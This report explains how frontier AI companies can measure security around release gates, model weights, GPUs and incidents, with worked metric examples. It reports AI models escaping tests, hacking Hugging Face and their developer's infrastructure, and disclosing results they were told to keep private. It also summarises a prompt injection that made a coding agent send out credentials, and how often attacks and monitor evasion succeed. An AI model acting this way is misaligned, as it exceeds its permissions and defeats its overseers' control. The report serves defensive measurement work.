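# Security metrics for frontier AI companies: evaluation gates, model weights, GPUs and incidents

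## What a frontier AI company has to protect, and who measures it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have to protect customer data, source code and trade secrets, like any other large technology firm. They also have to protect the models themselves, which might help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and the many thousands of chips that run them. Security metrics are the numbers these companies use to check whether their protections work.

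Most of what a frontier AI company needs to measure falls into four categories: release gates, model weights, GPUs and incidents. A release gate is a decision point where a model may not be extended to more users, tools or data until specified evidence exists, such as test results. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that do the arithmetic. An incident is, roughly, an event in which a protection fails and someone has to respond. There seems to be no common standard for measuring all four together. A figure may be one that a company publishes, a law requires or a researcher has proposed, and readers need to know which before relying on it.

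### From training run to release

Building a model starts with pre-training, a computing job in which developers feed it enormous amounts of text, images and other data. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or similar chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. During training the company saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in the run, so that it doesn't have to start over after a hardware fault. Each checkpoint is a usable model of a sort, so a security team that guards only the finished model leaves most of the copies unprotected.

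In post-training, the next stage, developers refine the model with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Models learn much of their ability to refuse dangerous requests at this stage, so a model can be very capable some time before it has learned what to refuse. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, an October 2026 post, also notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training.

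For that reason, a company can place a gate in the middle of training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those engineers write in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration and concedes that the argument is hard to make as rigorous for an AI model as for an aircraft.

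The company's own staff usually get the model next, often before any public release. During this internal deployment, they may connect the model to code and training systems that customers can't access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a sequence of research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages.

However, some internal models are not meant for public release. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on internally deployed models, lists several kinds that a company may keep for itself. Testers use versions without safeguards to see what a model can do when it refuses nothing. Researchers deliberately train "model organisms" to misbehave, for instance by faking good conduct, so that they can study the problem. Other models exist only for internal work, such as monitoring other models. The essay warns that some derivatives may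 never be evaluated, because nobody plans to release them. A count of evaluation gates that starts from public releases leaves these internal models out, although they include some of the most dangerous ones the company has.

Outsiders may also test the model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four organisations that evaluate or study AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Testing with this much access makes the evidence at a gate more believable, but it also increases the number of people who can reach sensitive material.

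The most familiar evaluation gate is the one before public release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes an example. OpenAI had concluded that its model Astra met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own rules, meaning that a suitably equipped Astra could discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them largely on its own. The rules then required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards. OpenAI says it held back a later model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards.

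Customers normally use a released model over the internet, through an app or a programming interface, and never receive the weights. Testing continues after release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, reports that Microsoft has committed to reassess the models its policy covers at least every six months, because further training and new tools can add capabilities to a model that has already passed. Incidents can happen at any stage, including during a training run, in an internal test or years after launch.

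### Why weights and chips need protection

Weights are billions of numbers stored in files. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two nodes in a neural network, the kind of program behind today's models, and training adjusts these strengths. To run the model, one loads the weights onto suitable chips and calculates with them. Exfiltration of the weights, meaning their unauthorized copying out of the company's systems, would therefore give a thief the model, the product of the whole training run, for little more than the cost of the break-in.

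Someone who steals a model's weights can avoid or remove the developer's safeguards, the measures that stop or detect dangerous use. Some safeguards are separate from the weights, such as a classifier that blocks certain answers or a system that flags abusive accounts. These run on the developer's computers, so the stolen copy runs without them. Other safeguards are refusals trained into the weights, and anyone who holds the weights can train them out. Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, show how easy this is. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions "abliteration", the removal of a model's safety constraints, and quotes Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, who calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless". The developer also cannot see what happens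 on someone else's hardware or recall the stolen copy.

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for protection far beyond standard practice for other commercial technologies. It recommended two-party control, under which nobody has standing access to critical systems and anyone who needs access must ask a colleague for it, for a limited time and with a stated reason.

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Inside the company, the weights and chips are already together, so a large GPU fleet is a means of misuse as well as an expensive asset. Without taking anything out of the company, a person or program able to start a job there could run a version of the model without safeguards, train the refusals out of a copy, or train a new model that no one approved. On a busy research cluster, the job might look like ordinary work. Partly for this reason, companies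 have begun to tie jobs to permissions. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI introduced in November 2026. It assigns each research job an identification number and denies further model output to any job that the company has ordered to stop.

### Whom the company guards against

OpenAI's security program has to stop attacks by insiders, cybercriminals and nation states, a company spokesperson says in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story published by The Indian Express. The cases in the story suggest that these groups overlap.

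In 2023 a hacker reached OpenAI's internal messaging. The security firm Hacktron AI says that in July 2026 three of its researchers used a rival company's model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems, including the repository that held most of OpenAI's code. The researchers reported what they found, but a criminal could have taken the same route. OpenAI says that the repository does not contain model weights.

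A state may steal AI secrets through an insider. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee in a case about the theft of thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China. A state may also go after a model's capabilities without taking its weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports a warning from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA that Chinese AI companies are collecting the outputs of American frontier models and training their own models on them, a technique called distillation. Distillation can work through customer access, so a company could keep its weights completely secure and still lose much of their value.

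Insiders do not always want weights either. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* (2026) is about an engineer whom prosecutors accuse of bugging a conference room; these are charges, not a conviction.

Attackers can also get in through suppliers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorized group used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, on the day the company launched a limited release. Unauthorized use is a smaller loss than copied weights, because the company can cut off access.

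Since 2026 the list has also had to include the company's own AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped from internal tests that summer and hacked other companies. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the OpenAI models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

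RAND, an American research institute, grades the security of model weights on five levels, according to the class of attacker each level would probably stop. It does this because defences that stop a criminal gang may do little against an intelligence service.

### Who runs the gate and who reports on it

Inside the company, the security team controls access to systems, watches for intrusions and leads the response to them. It usually reports to a chief information security officer. Evaluation teams, mostly researchers, test what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. An infrastructure team runs the clusters and the software that assigns chips to jobs. Someone senior approves the release, and the board oversees all of this work. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it. Magic, a smaller developer,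 has promised its board a quarterly report.

Much of this division of labour appears in a company's frontier safety framework. This is a policy that commits the company to test for certain dangerous capabilities and to add protections once a model has them. When it releases a major model, the company also publishes a system card with the test results and a description of the safeguards. A risk report covers the company's models together, including those that only staff use, and describes the danger that remains.

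The frameworks that METR compared place the final decision in quite different hands:

| Company | Who decides, under its framework as of December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Senior leadership, in a go/no-go decision that draws on the safeguards evaluation |
| Cohere | The Chief Scientist, by delegation from the chief executive |
| Meta | A leadership team, which can approve the model or ask for more testing or mitigation |
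| Microsoft | The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Naver | The board or its risk management committee, on risks that a working group brings to it |

None of the five leaves the decision to its security team. Amazon comes closest to involving that team, because its evaluators must report any result above a critical threshold to the head of the model development team, the legal counsel and the Chief Security Officer.

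Security functions nevertheless often report on gates that they do not run, for decent reasons. The evaluators' findings determine what the security team has to do. Eleven of the twelve frameworks contain commitments on protecting weights, and a model that crosses a capability threshold generally needs stronger protection than its predecessor, so a late or missing evaluation can leave the security team guarding a model at the wrong level. Some of the evidence at a gate is also security evidence, such as whether the isolation of a test environment held. And people who want to ship a model, or who designed its tests, are not independent enough to be well placed to count how often somebody skipped them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI separates the roles in a similar way, requiring signatories to assign responsibility for owning a risk, for monitoring it and for giving independent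 assurance about it.

The arrangement is weak because the security team depends on what other teams tell it, and no team takes responsibility for some things. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said in the story carried by The Indian Express that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, closed-off environments where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified the tools for their own work, and no one consistently checked the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now conducts regular reviews.

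The teams and the rules can also change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In August the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its thresholds, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If a company reports that 95 per cent of its models passed through a gate in June and again in December, the two figures may rest on different thresholds and different testers.

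## How to build a metric that measures an outcome

Every metric needs a written definition first, so that its figures stay comparable over time. AI companies can borrow methods from ordinary cybersecurity. NIST, the American standards agency, publishes a guide to measuring information security. The research firm Gartner promotes "outcome-driven metrics", which in cybersecurity measure the levels of protection that different kinds of control create, according to its glossary entry *outcome driven metrics*.

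One outcome metric is the time a company takes to remediate an incident. FutureCIO's *Metrics to transform cybersecurity measurement, reporting and investment*, a reprinted Gartner text, compares a company that takes 16 hours with one that takes 30, which gives an intruder 14 more hours to do damage. A count of the attacks that a firewall blocked is much harder to interpret, because it goes up whether attackers try harder, somebody changes a setting or protection improves. *Beyond the Data Dump* (2026), by the research firm IDC, criticizes the practice of giving management patching statistics when it asks whether the company is OK. Patching can still supply an outcome metric. iTnews' *What cybersecurity metrics should I report to my board?* suggests the number of days to patch critical systems, which is roughly how long an attacker can keep using a known vulnerability.

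Gartner's *Use Outcome-Driven Metrics to Mediate GenAI Risks* proposes six categories of metrics for generative AI: risk assessment of each use, data readiness, application security, quality assurance, suppliers, and staff training. These suit companies that use AI. None covers model weights or training chips, so a frontier developer can borrow the method but has to write its own definitions.

### What a definition contains

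NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) lists the fields that a documented measure needs, including a goal, a scope, a formula, a target, a data source and the people responsible. The FutureCIO text says of the formula, "if you don't have a calculation, you have nothing." Gartner's full definitions also include the question that the metric is used to answer and, for anything timed, when the clock starts.

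The table below gives such a definition for an invented metric. The example company runs AI agents internally and uses a classifier that reads each command an agent issues and can block it.

| Part | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How many of our internal agents work behind the automatic check? |
| Numerator | Agents whose every command goes through the check |
| Denominator | All agents that ran on company systems, including test versions and one-off experiments |
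| Time window | The last calendar month |
| Data source | Job records from the computing clusters, matched against the check's logs |
| Owner | The head of infrastructure security |
| Target | 100 per cent, apart from recorded exceptions with an end date |
| Decision if missed | Unchecked agents lose network access until they are behind the check |

Schroeder and colleagues recommend that, where possible, different people collect and own the data, to avoid a conflict of interest. Gartner recommends setting the target through a protection-level agreement, in which executives and security staff agree on a measurable level of protection at a stated cost. Without such an agreement, nobody can judge whether a result of 90 per cent is good or bad.

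NIST's list of fields does not include the last row, although the guide suggests that a report on a measure could mention the decision that should follow. It is better to settle that decision before anyone has a missed target to explain away.

### Activity, coverage, effectiveness and harm

A security metric can measure work done (activity), the share of cases that a control reaches (coverage), how often the control succeeds when it matters (effectiveness), or the damage that happens anyway (harm). NIST's guide uses slightly different categories: implementation, effectiveness, efficiency and impact, where efficiency is about speed and impact includes costs, fines and public trust. Keeping activity separate is useful for an AI company because people easily mistake it for protection.

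Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, illustrates all four. In its original design, it asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The number of prompts it shows is an activity metric. The share of sessions with the prompts switched on is a coverage metric. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts, so coverage at the start of interactive sessions is at most 75 per cent.

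Effectiveness is harder to measure than activity. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93 per cent of permission prompts, and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97 per cent. A control like this is clearly active, because it interrupts users often, but it may have little effect on which actions go ahead.

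The approval rate doesn't measure how carefully people review commands, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. A better metric is how often people refuse commands they should refuse. Anthropic measured this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier makes the decision instead, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

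The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support a product decision. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still let more than half through.

To measure harm, Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users normally choose their own mode, so some of the gap may come from differences in their work. The rate across all sessions could be far lower, because these figures cover only flagged sessions.

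### The denominator decides the result

Suppose the invented company above has 40 internal agents in its inventory, and 38 of them are behind the check. It reports 95 per cent. Then someone compares the inventory with the clusters' job records and finds 20 more agents. Some are abandoned experiments that are still running, some are test versions without safeguards, and one is a tool that a research team built for itself.

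| | Agents | Behind the check | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the inventory | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Omitted from it | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| All agents | 60 | 40 | 67% |

Coverage drops from 95 to 67 per cent, and the number of unprotected agents rises from 2 to 20. The 10 per cent in the middle row is invented, but a low figure there is realistic, because whatever kept an agent off the list, such as haste or a team working outside the normal process, probably also kept it away from the check.

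Measuring coverage also creates bad incentives. If the company deletes one unprotected agent from its inventory, coverage rises from 95 to 97 per cent (38 of 39), although no more agents are protected than before. If an employee finds a forgotten, unprotected agent, coverage falls, so a manager who punishes falls in coverage discourages employees from looking for forgotten agents.

The best defence is to build the denominator from records kept for reasons other than looking secure, such as cluster job logs or bills. The company can also publish the raw counts beside the percentage and report newly found systems separately. Schroeder and colleagues similarly argue that data from an incident database is suspect if only a few parts of the organisation report to it. IDC describes "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff adopt without telling anyone, as widespread and largely untracked, so an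 official list is likely to be incomplete.

What a count of zero shows also depends on the denominator. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a town survey about burglary. If 99 per cent of residents answer and none reports a burglary, burglary there is at least rare. If only 10 per cent answer, a count of zero is much weaker evidence that burglary is rare.

### What a clean run of tests proves

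Many of the failures that worry AI companies are rare, so tests often find none. If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n.

If the system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5 per cent. Any higher failure rate would make n passes in a row even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

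A model that passes 300 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1 per cent. If it handles a million similar requests a day, that would mean 10,000 failures daily. The 1 per cent figure is a worst case rather than an estimate. The true rate may well be zero, but the tests have not shown that.

Medical researchers use the rule to interpret trials in which no patient had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. The exact formula is better for smaller samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a preprint on evaluating AI systems, reports no false alarms in 20 cases and an upper limit of 13.9 per cent on the false-alarm rate, where 3/n would give 15. The evaluation still passed because the protocol had set a tolerance of 20 per cent beforehand.

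The same medical paper discusses how thorough the search for side effects was. Thoroughness also matters in AI tests, which are often graded by another model. If the grader detects only half of the failures, 300 tests with no recorded failure are compatible with a true failure rate of 2 per cent.

Very low failure rates take many trials to demonstrate. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, and showing that it happens less than once in a million takes three million. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. AdvBench is large enough to test for harms that occur about once in 100 attempts, which takes 299 prompts with no harmful responses. It is nearly useless for telling a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, because a result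 with no harmful responses is 77 per cent as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Kaur concludes that for the rarest and most catastrophic harms, companies should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

A system may also fail in a way that no test has yet produced. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method for putting an upper bound on the probability of such a failure, and tries it in 1,000 simulated evaluations, each with 3,000 sessions drawn at random from a pool of 4,961. Like the 3/n rule, the method relies on tests that come from the same population as real use.

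### Why the rule fails against an attacker

An attacker does not draw requests at random. He looks for the 1 per cent that works and then uses it again and again.

Anthropic describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt disguised as routine instructions. The prompt was written to make the agent read a file of login credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 tries. If this prompt had been one of 10,000 in a random test set, it would hardly have changed the average failure rate, but the failure rate against an attacker who knows the prompt is 96 per cent.

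Attackers can succeed more often by trying more times, even without skill. On a benchmark of attacks against agents, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1 per cent of the time with a single attempt and 5 to 6 per cent of the time with 100 adaptive attempts. Repetition alone could explain the increase, since 100 independent attempts at 0.1 per cent each would succeed at least once about 9.5 per cent of the time. The observed rate may be lower because the weaknesses are concentrated in a few scenarios and the rest are nearly impossible to break. A metric for attack success therefore needs to include the number of attempts the attacker had.

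A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5 per cent of responses even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make output as predictable as possible. With only a few tries per prompt, the estimated failure rate was close to zero.

Anthropic's evidence for auto mode shows why a result of zero needs careful interpretation. The company commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios in which hidden instructions are meant to hijack an agent, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested with auto mode. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.4 per cent on the attack success rate. But ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent trials, and counting scenarios instead raises the bound to about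 4 per cent. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who could tune them on the current models might do better.

The attacks could work, since 5.83 per cent of them got through the comparable mode of OpenAI's coding agent. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The zero result is therefore very weak evidence about the classifier, though it is good evidence about the models.

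Kaur's analysis explains why skilled attackers are still worth the money. A test's value depends on how well it separates a safe system from an unsafe one. In an illustrative calculation, an attack campaign breaks an unsafe system 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary benchmark prompts with clean results. If the campaign breaks both systems equally often, its failure provides no evidence of safety, however high its success rate.

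### Goodhart's law

When a company rewards people for a number, they find ways to improve the number, and it stops being a good measure. This is known as Goodhart's law. Without being dishonest, a team can leave agents out of the inventory, run 3,000 easy tests instead of 300 hard ones, or declare an incident over too early. Schroeder and colleagues point out that a phishing test with an obviously fake email may produce a better score while revealing less about whether staff would recognise a convincing fake.

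Metrics can also crowd out judgment. When a meeting goes through the targets one by one, an engineer may never get to raise a well-founded worry about a system that meets all of them.

One way to deter gaming is to pair each metric with another that gets worse when people game the first. A classifier can avoid missing dangerous commands by blocking everything, so companies should report its miss rate and false-alarm rate together. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both for an earlier version of auto mode's two-stage classifier. The first stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless commands and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. If Anthropic had published only the false-alarm rate, readers would have seen a roughly twentyfold improvement without learning that the classifier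 missed more dangerous commands.

The false alarm rate comes from 10,000 real commands, but the miss rate comes from only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. For controls that slow people down, Claude Mandy, a Gartner analyst, suggests counting hours of delay and complaints from staff. Either measure would suit being reported alongside a blocking metric.

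A company can also have outsiders do the testing with material it has not seen. Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had beaten auto mode. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it on a second set it had withheld. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had caught. This is decent evidence that Anthropic had fixed more than the examples it was shown, though Anthropic chose the tester and published the result itself.

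A hidden set of tests loses its value once the company has seen the failures and fixed them, so the tests have to change. That makes results harder to compare over time, because a worse score may only mean harder tests. A company can keep some tests unchanged to show the trend and replace the rest. The choice of sample can also greatly affect the result. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test on 128 ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode as a whole let through 81 per cent of the dangerous actions. Many of the risky actions were file edits that never reached the classifier.

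These replies deal with gaming better than with the loss of judgment. Schroeder and colleagues give more modest advice on the loss of judgment. They suggest starting with few metrics and expecting most organisations to combine numbers with qualitative assessment. In practice, someone who knows the system could write a few sentences beside each figure, and be allowed to say when it is misleading.

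## Evaluation gates: how many model releases and uses are tested first

A release gate protects a company only when people go through it. Gate coverage is the share of decisions to widen a model's access for which the company had all the required evidence beforehand:

gate coverage = decisions with all required evidence beforehand ÷ all decisions to widen access

The name and the formula are illustrative. Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for their gates, but neither seems to publish a figure like this.

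A test that finishes after a release cannot have influenced the decision to release, so the record of each decision needs to show when the last required result arrived and when access widened.

Before testing starts, the company also has to decide what evidence it will require. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an argument that a model is far enough from a dangerous capability. Its most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve them beforehand, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its frontier safety framework. That is a fair reason, but without a list, people are tempted to decide afterwards that whatever evidence they have is enough. A team can write a short list of required evidence for each decision and change it for the next model.

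### Which decisions to count

Public releases are the easiest decisions to count, and they are only one kind among several. The evidence in the last column is illustrative.

| Decision | What changes | Evidence a gate might require |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone can use the model | Tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards |
| Internal deployment | Staff connect the model to company code and systems | Tests for sabotage and for evading supervision |
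| New tools or internet access | The model can act on other computers | Tests with those tools, and a check of what the model can reach |
| Fine-tuned variant | Further training alters the model's behaviour | A repeat of every test that the training could affect |
| Version with fewer refusals | Some users get answers that the standard model withholds | A list of users, an end date and a test of the isolation |
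| Partner access | Contractors or outside testers use the model | A check that the safeguards also run for them |
| Continuation of a training run | The model may become more capable | Results from the latest checkpoint |

A list of public releases would leave out the models behind several of the worst incidents of 2026. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* covers two disclosures that OpenAI made within days of each other. In one case, versions of GPT‑5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable pre-release model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the other, OpenAI pulled back an unreleased model after several incidents, including one in which the model hacked its way onto the internet and publicly posted benchmark results that OpenAI had told it to keep private.

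Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's models also gained unauthorized access to real computer systems while running without cyber safeguards for evaluation. In three incidents, a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's test environment let the models online. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had given the model internet access on purpose. The institute's choice is easy to count as a decision, but a denominator built from the minutes of review meetings would miss the misconfiguration, because nobody decided that the models should be online. The company should therefore also check access logs and changes in network permissions.

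Anthropic has no plan to release an internal model it calls Model 2, which appears more powerful than its Mythos models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what developers intended) is less likely to come from external than internal use.

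### An illustrative quarter

Suppose a company makes 20 decisions to widen access in a quarter. In 17 cases, all the evidence is ready. In two, a senior manager signs an exception, which is a recorded, time-limited permission to go ahead without some of the evidence. In the last case, a team connects a new coding model to the company's internal agents and nobody tells the reviewers. Gate coverage is 85 per cent, but that figure depends on how the company counts exceptions.

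| Treatment of the two exceptions | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as incomplete | 17 ÷ 20 | 85% |
| Leave them out | 17 ÷ 18 | 94% |
| Count them as complete | 19 ÷ 20 | 95% |

The first version is the best headline figure, because even a well-justified exception does not supply the missing evidence. But this version treats a risk that a manager considered and accepted the same way as a model that reviewers never heard of, so the company should print the three counts (17 complete, two exceptions, one missed) beside the percentage.

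With only 20 decisions, each one is worth five percentage points, so a rise to 90 per cent next quarter might mean only that one team remembered to send an email. The company can also inflate the figure by counting trivial changes, such as giving one more employee access to an old model. If it adds ten of these a quarter and documents them all, coverage rises to 27 out of 30, or 90 per cent, even though the same coding model was still missed. To prevent this, the company can set a written rule before the quarter starts about which changes are big enough to count.

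### Weighting by use

The missed coding model may turn out to be popular. Suppose that it accounts for 40 per cent of the quarter's internal agent hours, where an agent hour is one AI agent running for one hour. The company missed one decision in 20, yet two-fifths of its agents' work runs on a model that never went through the gate. A second version of the metric captures this:

use-weighted coverage = agent hours on models with all required evidence ÷ all agent hours

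If the agents ran for 100,000 hours, including 40,000 on the missed model and 5,000 on the two models with exceptions, use-weighted coverage is 55,000 ÷ 100,000, or 55 per cent. The hours on the missed model alone limit coverage to 60 per cent.

Anthropic had a gap of this sort. In May 2025 it first deployed models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors' conversations went without these classifiers until April 2026. This might count as a single missed case of partner access if the metric counts decisions, but it counts as 133 million chats if the metric is weighted by use.

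Weighting by use can hide missed gates on dangerous models that few people use. If three testers spend 50 hours with a version that refuses nothing, they add 0.05 per cent to the total above, so a missed gate there would barely change the result. Yet a model of this kind broke into Hugging Face. To keep such misses visible, the company could list, without any percentage, every missed decision about a model that has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold or runs without its usual safeguards.

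The weighted figure also can't be calculated on the day of the decision, because nobody knows yet how much people will use the model. A security team can use expected hours of use to decide which reviews to do first, and actual hours to report the result.

### Companion metrics

The evidence for a decision can be complete but out of date, rushed or about a slightly different model. Five more metrics help to catch these problems, shown here again with invented results for the same quarter.

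| Metric | Calculation | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint match | Decisions where the company deployed exactly the weights it tested ÷ decisions with complete evidence | 13 of 17 |
| Age of evidence | Days from the oldest required test to the decision | Median 24, longest 95 |
| Testing time | Days from the evaluators' receipt of the checkpoint to the decision | Median 9, shortest 2 |
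| Exceptions closed on time | Exceptions resolved by their end date ÷ exceptions due to end | 1 of 2 |
| Stops and delays | Proposals that reviewers refused, restricted or delayed ÷ proposals reviewed | 0 of 19 |

An engineer can check whether two sets of weights match by comparing their cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from the files. In the example, four models received more training between test and deployment, so only 13 of the 20 decisions (65 per cent) rested on complete evidence about the exact model deployed. Some of those changes may be harmless, but someone has to show that they are.

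A matching hash shows that the weights are the ones that were tested, but not whether anything around them has changed. In a case like that of Anthropic's contractors, the weights could match while a safeguard is missing. The comparison should therefore also include the model's tools, standing instructions and classifiers.

The company should report the age of its evidence in days as well as whether it met its limit. Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) includes its admission from October 2024 that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work that might underestimate a model. The change may well have improved the tests, but evidence 95 days old would have failed under the old limit and passed under the new one, so the pass rate would have improved even if practice had not changed.

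The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required reassessment not only after a set time but also after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with gains in training efficiency. During a fast training run, a two-week-old result may come from a much weaker model than the current one.

Testing time shows how much pressure evaluators are under, and the shortest time is often more revealing than the median. Anthropic admitted in *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of completed, changed or dropped safety goals, that interpretability work on new models risked taking longer than the initial release dates allowed. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings instead of relying only on its answers. If the release date is fixed, a company drops slow methods like these first, and it may still record the evidence as complete because nobody required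 them.

Every exception needs an end date, and a renewed exception should count as not closed on time. Otherwise a manager can extend it every month, and the company will report no late exceptions even if the missing evidence never arrives.

### Gates at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI reviews a model's safety between research, internal deployment and external deployment, and changes the balance of protections at each stage. During research, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once staff or customers get the model, alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more. OpenAI monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

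Reviews between stages are easy to count, but a model can gain new tools without changing stage. OpenAI says it considers a model's access as well as its capabilities when weighing the protections, so a large change may still prompt a review. A gate metric should include such changes whether or not they prompt one.

OpenAI has also begun to add gates during the research stage. It called for safety cases in September 2026, and two months later it said it had introduced them and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Coverage here would be the share of planned stopping points at which the safety case was ready before training continued. A company could score 100 per cent by planning only one stopping point, so it should also report how much training takes place between stopping points.

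Anthropic has treated internal use more leniently than public release. Until 19 October 2026, its goal was to complete an alignment audit before publicly deploying a model significantly more capable than those in its previous risk report. For an internal model with notable new risks, it could complete the audit "within a reasonable period of time" after deployment. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could (and "usually" would) allow temporary internal use before the audit was complete, provided the company finished the audit and sought a second approval.

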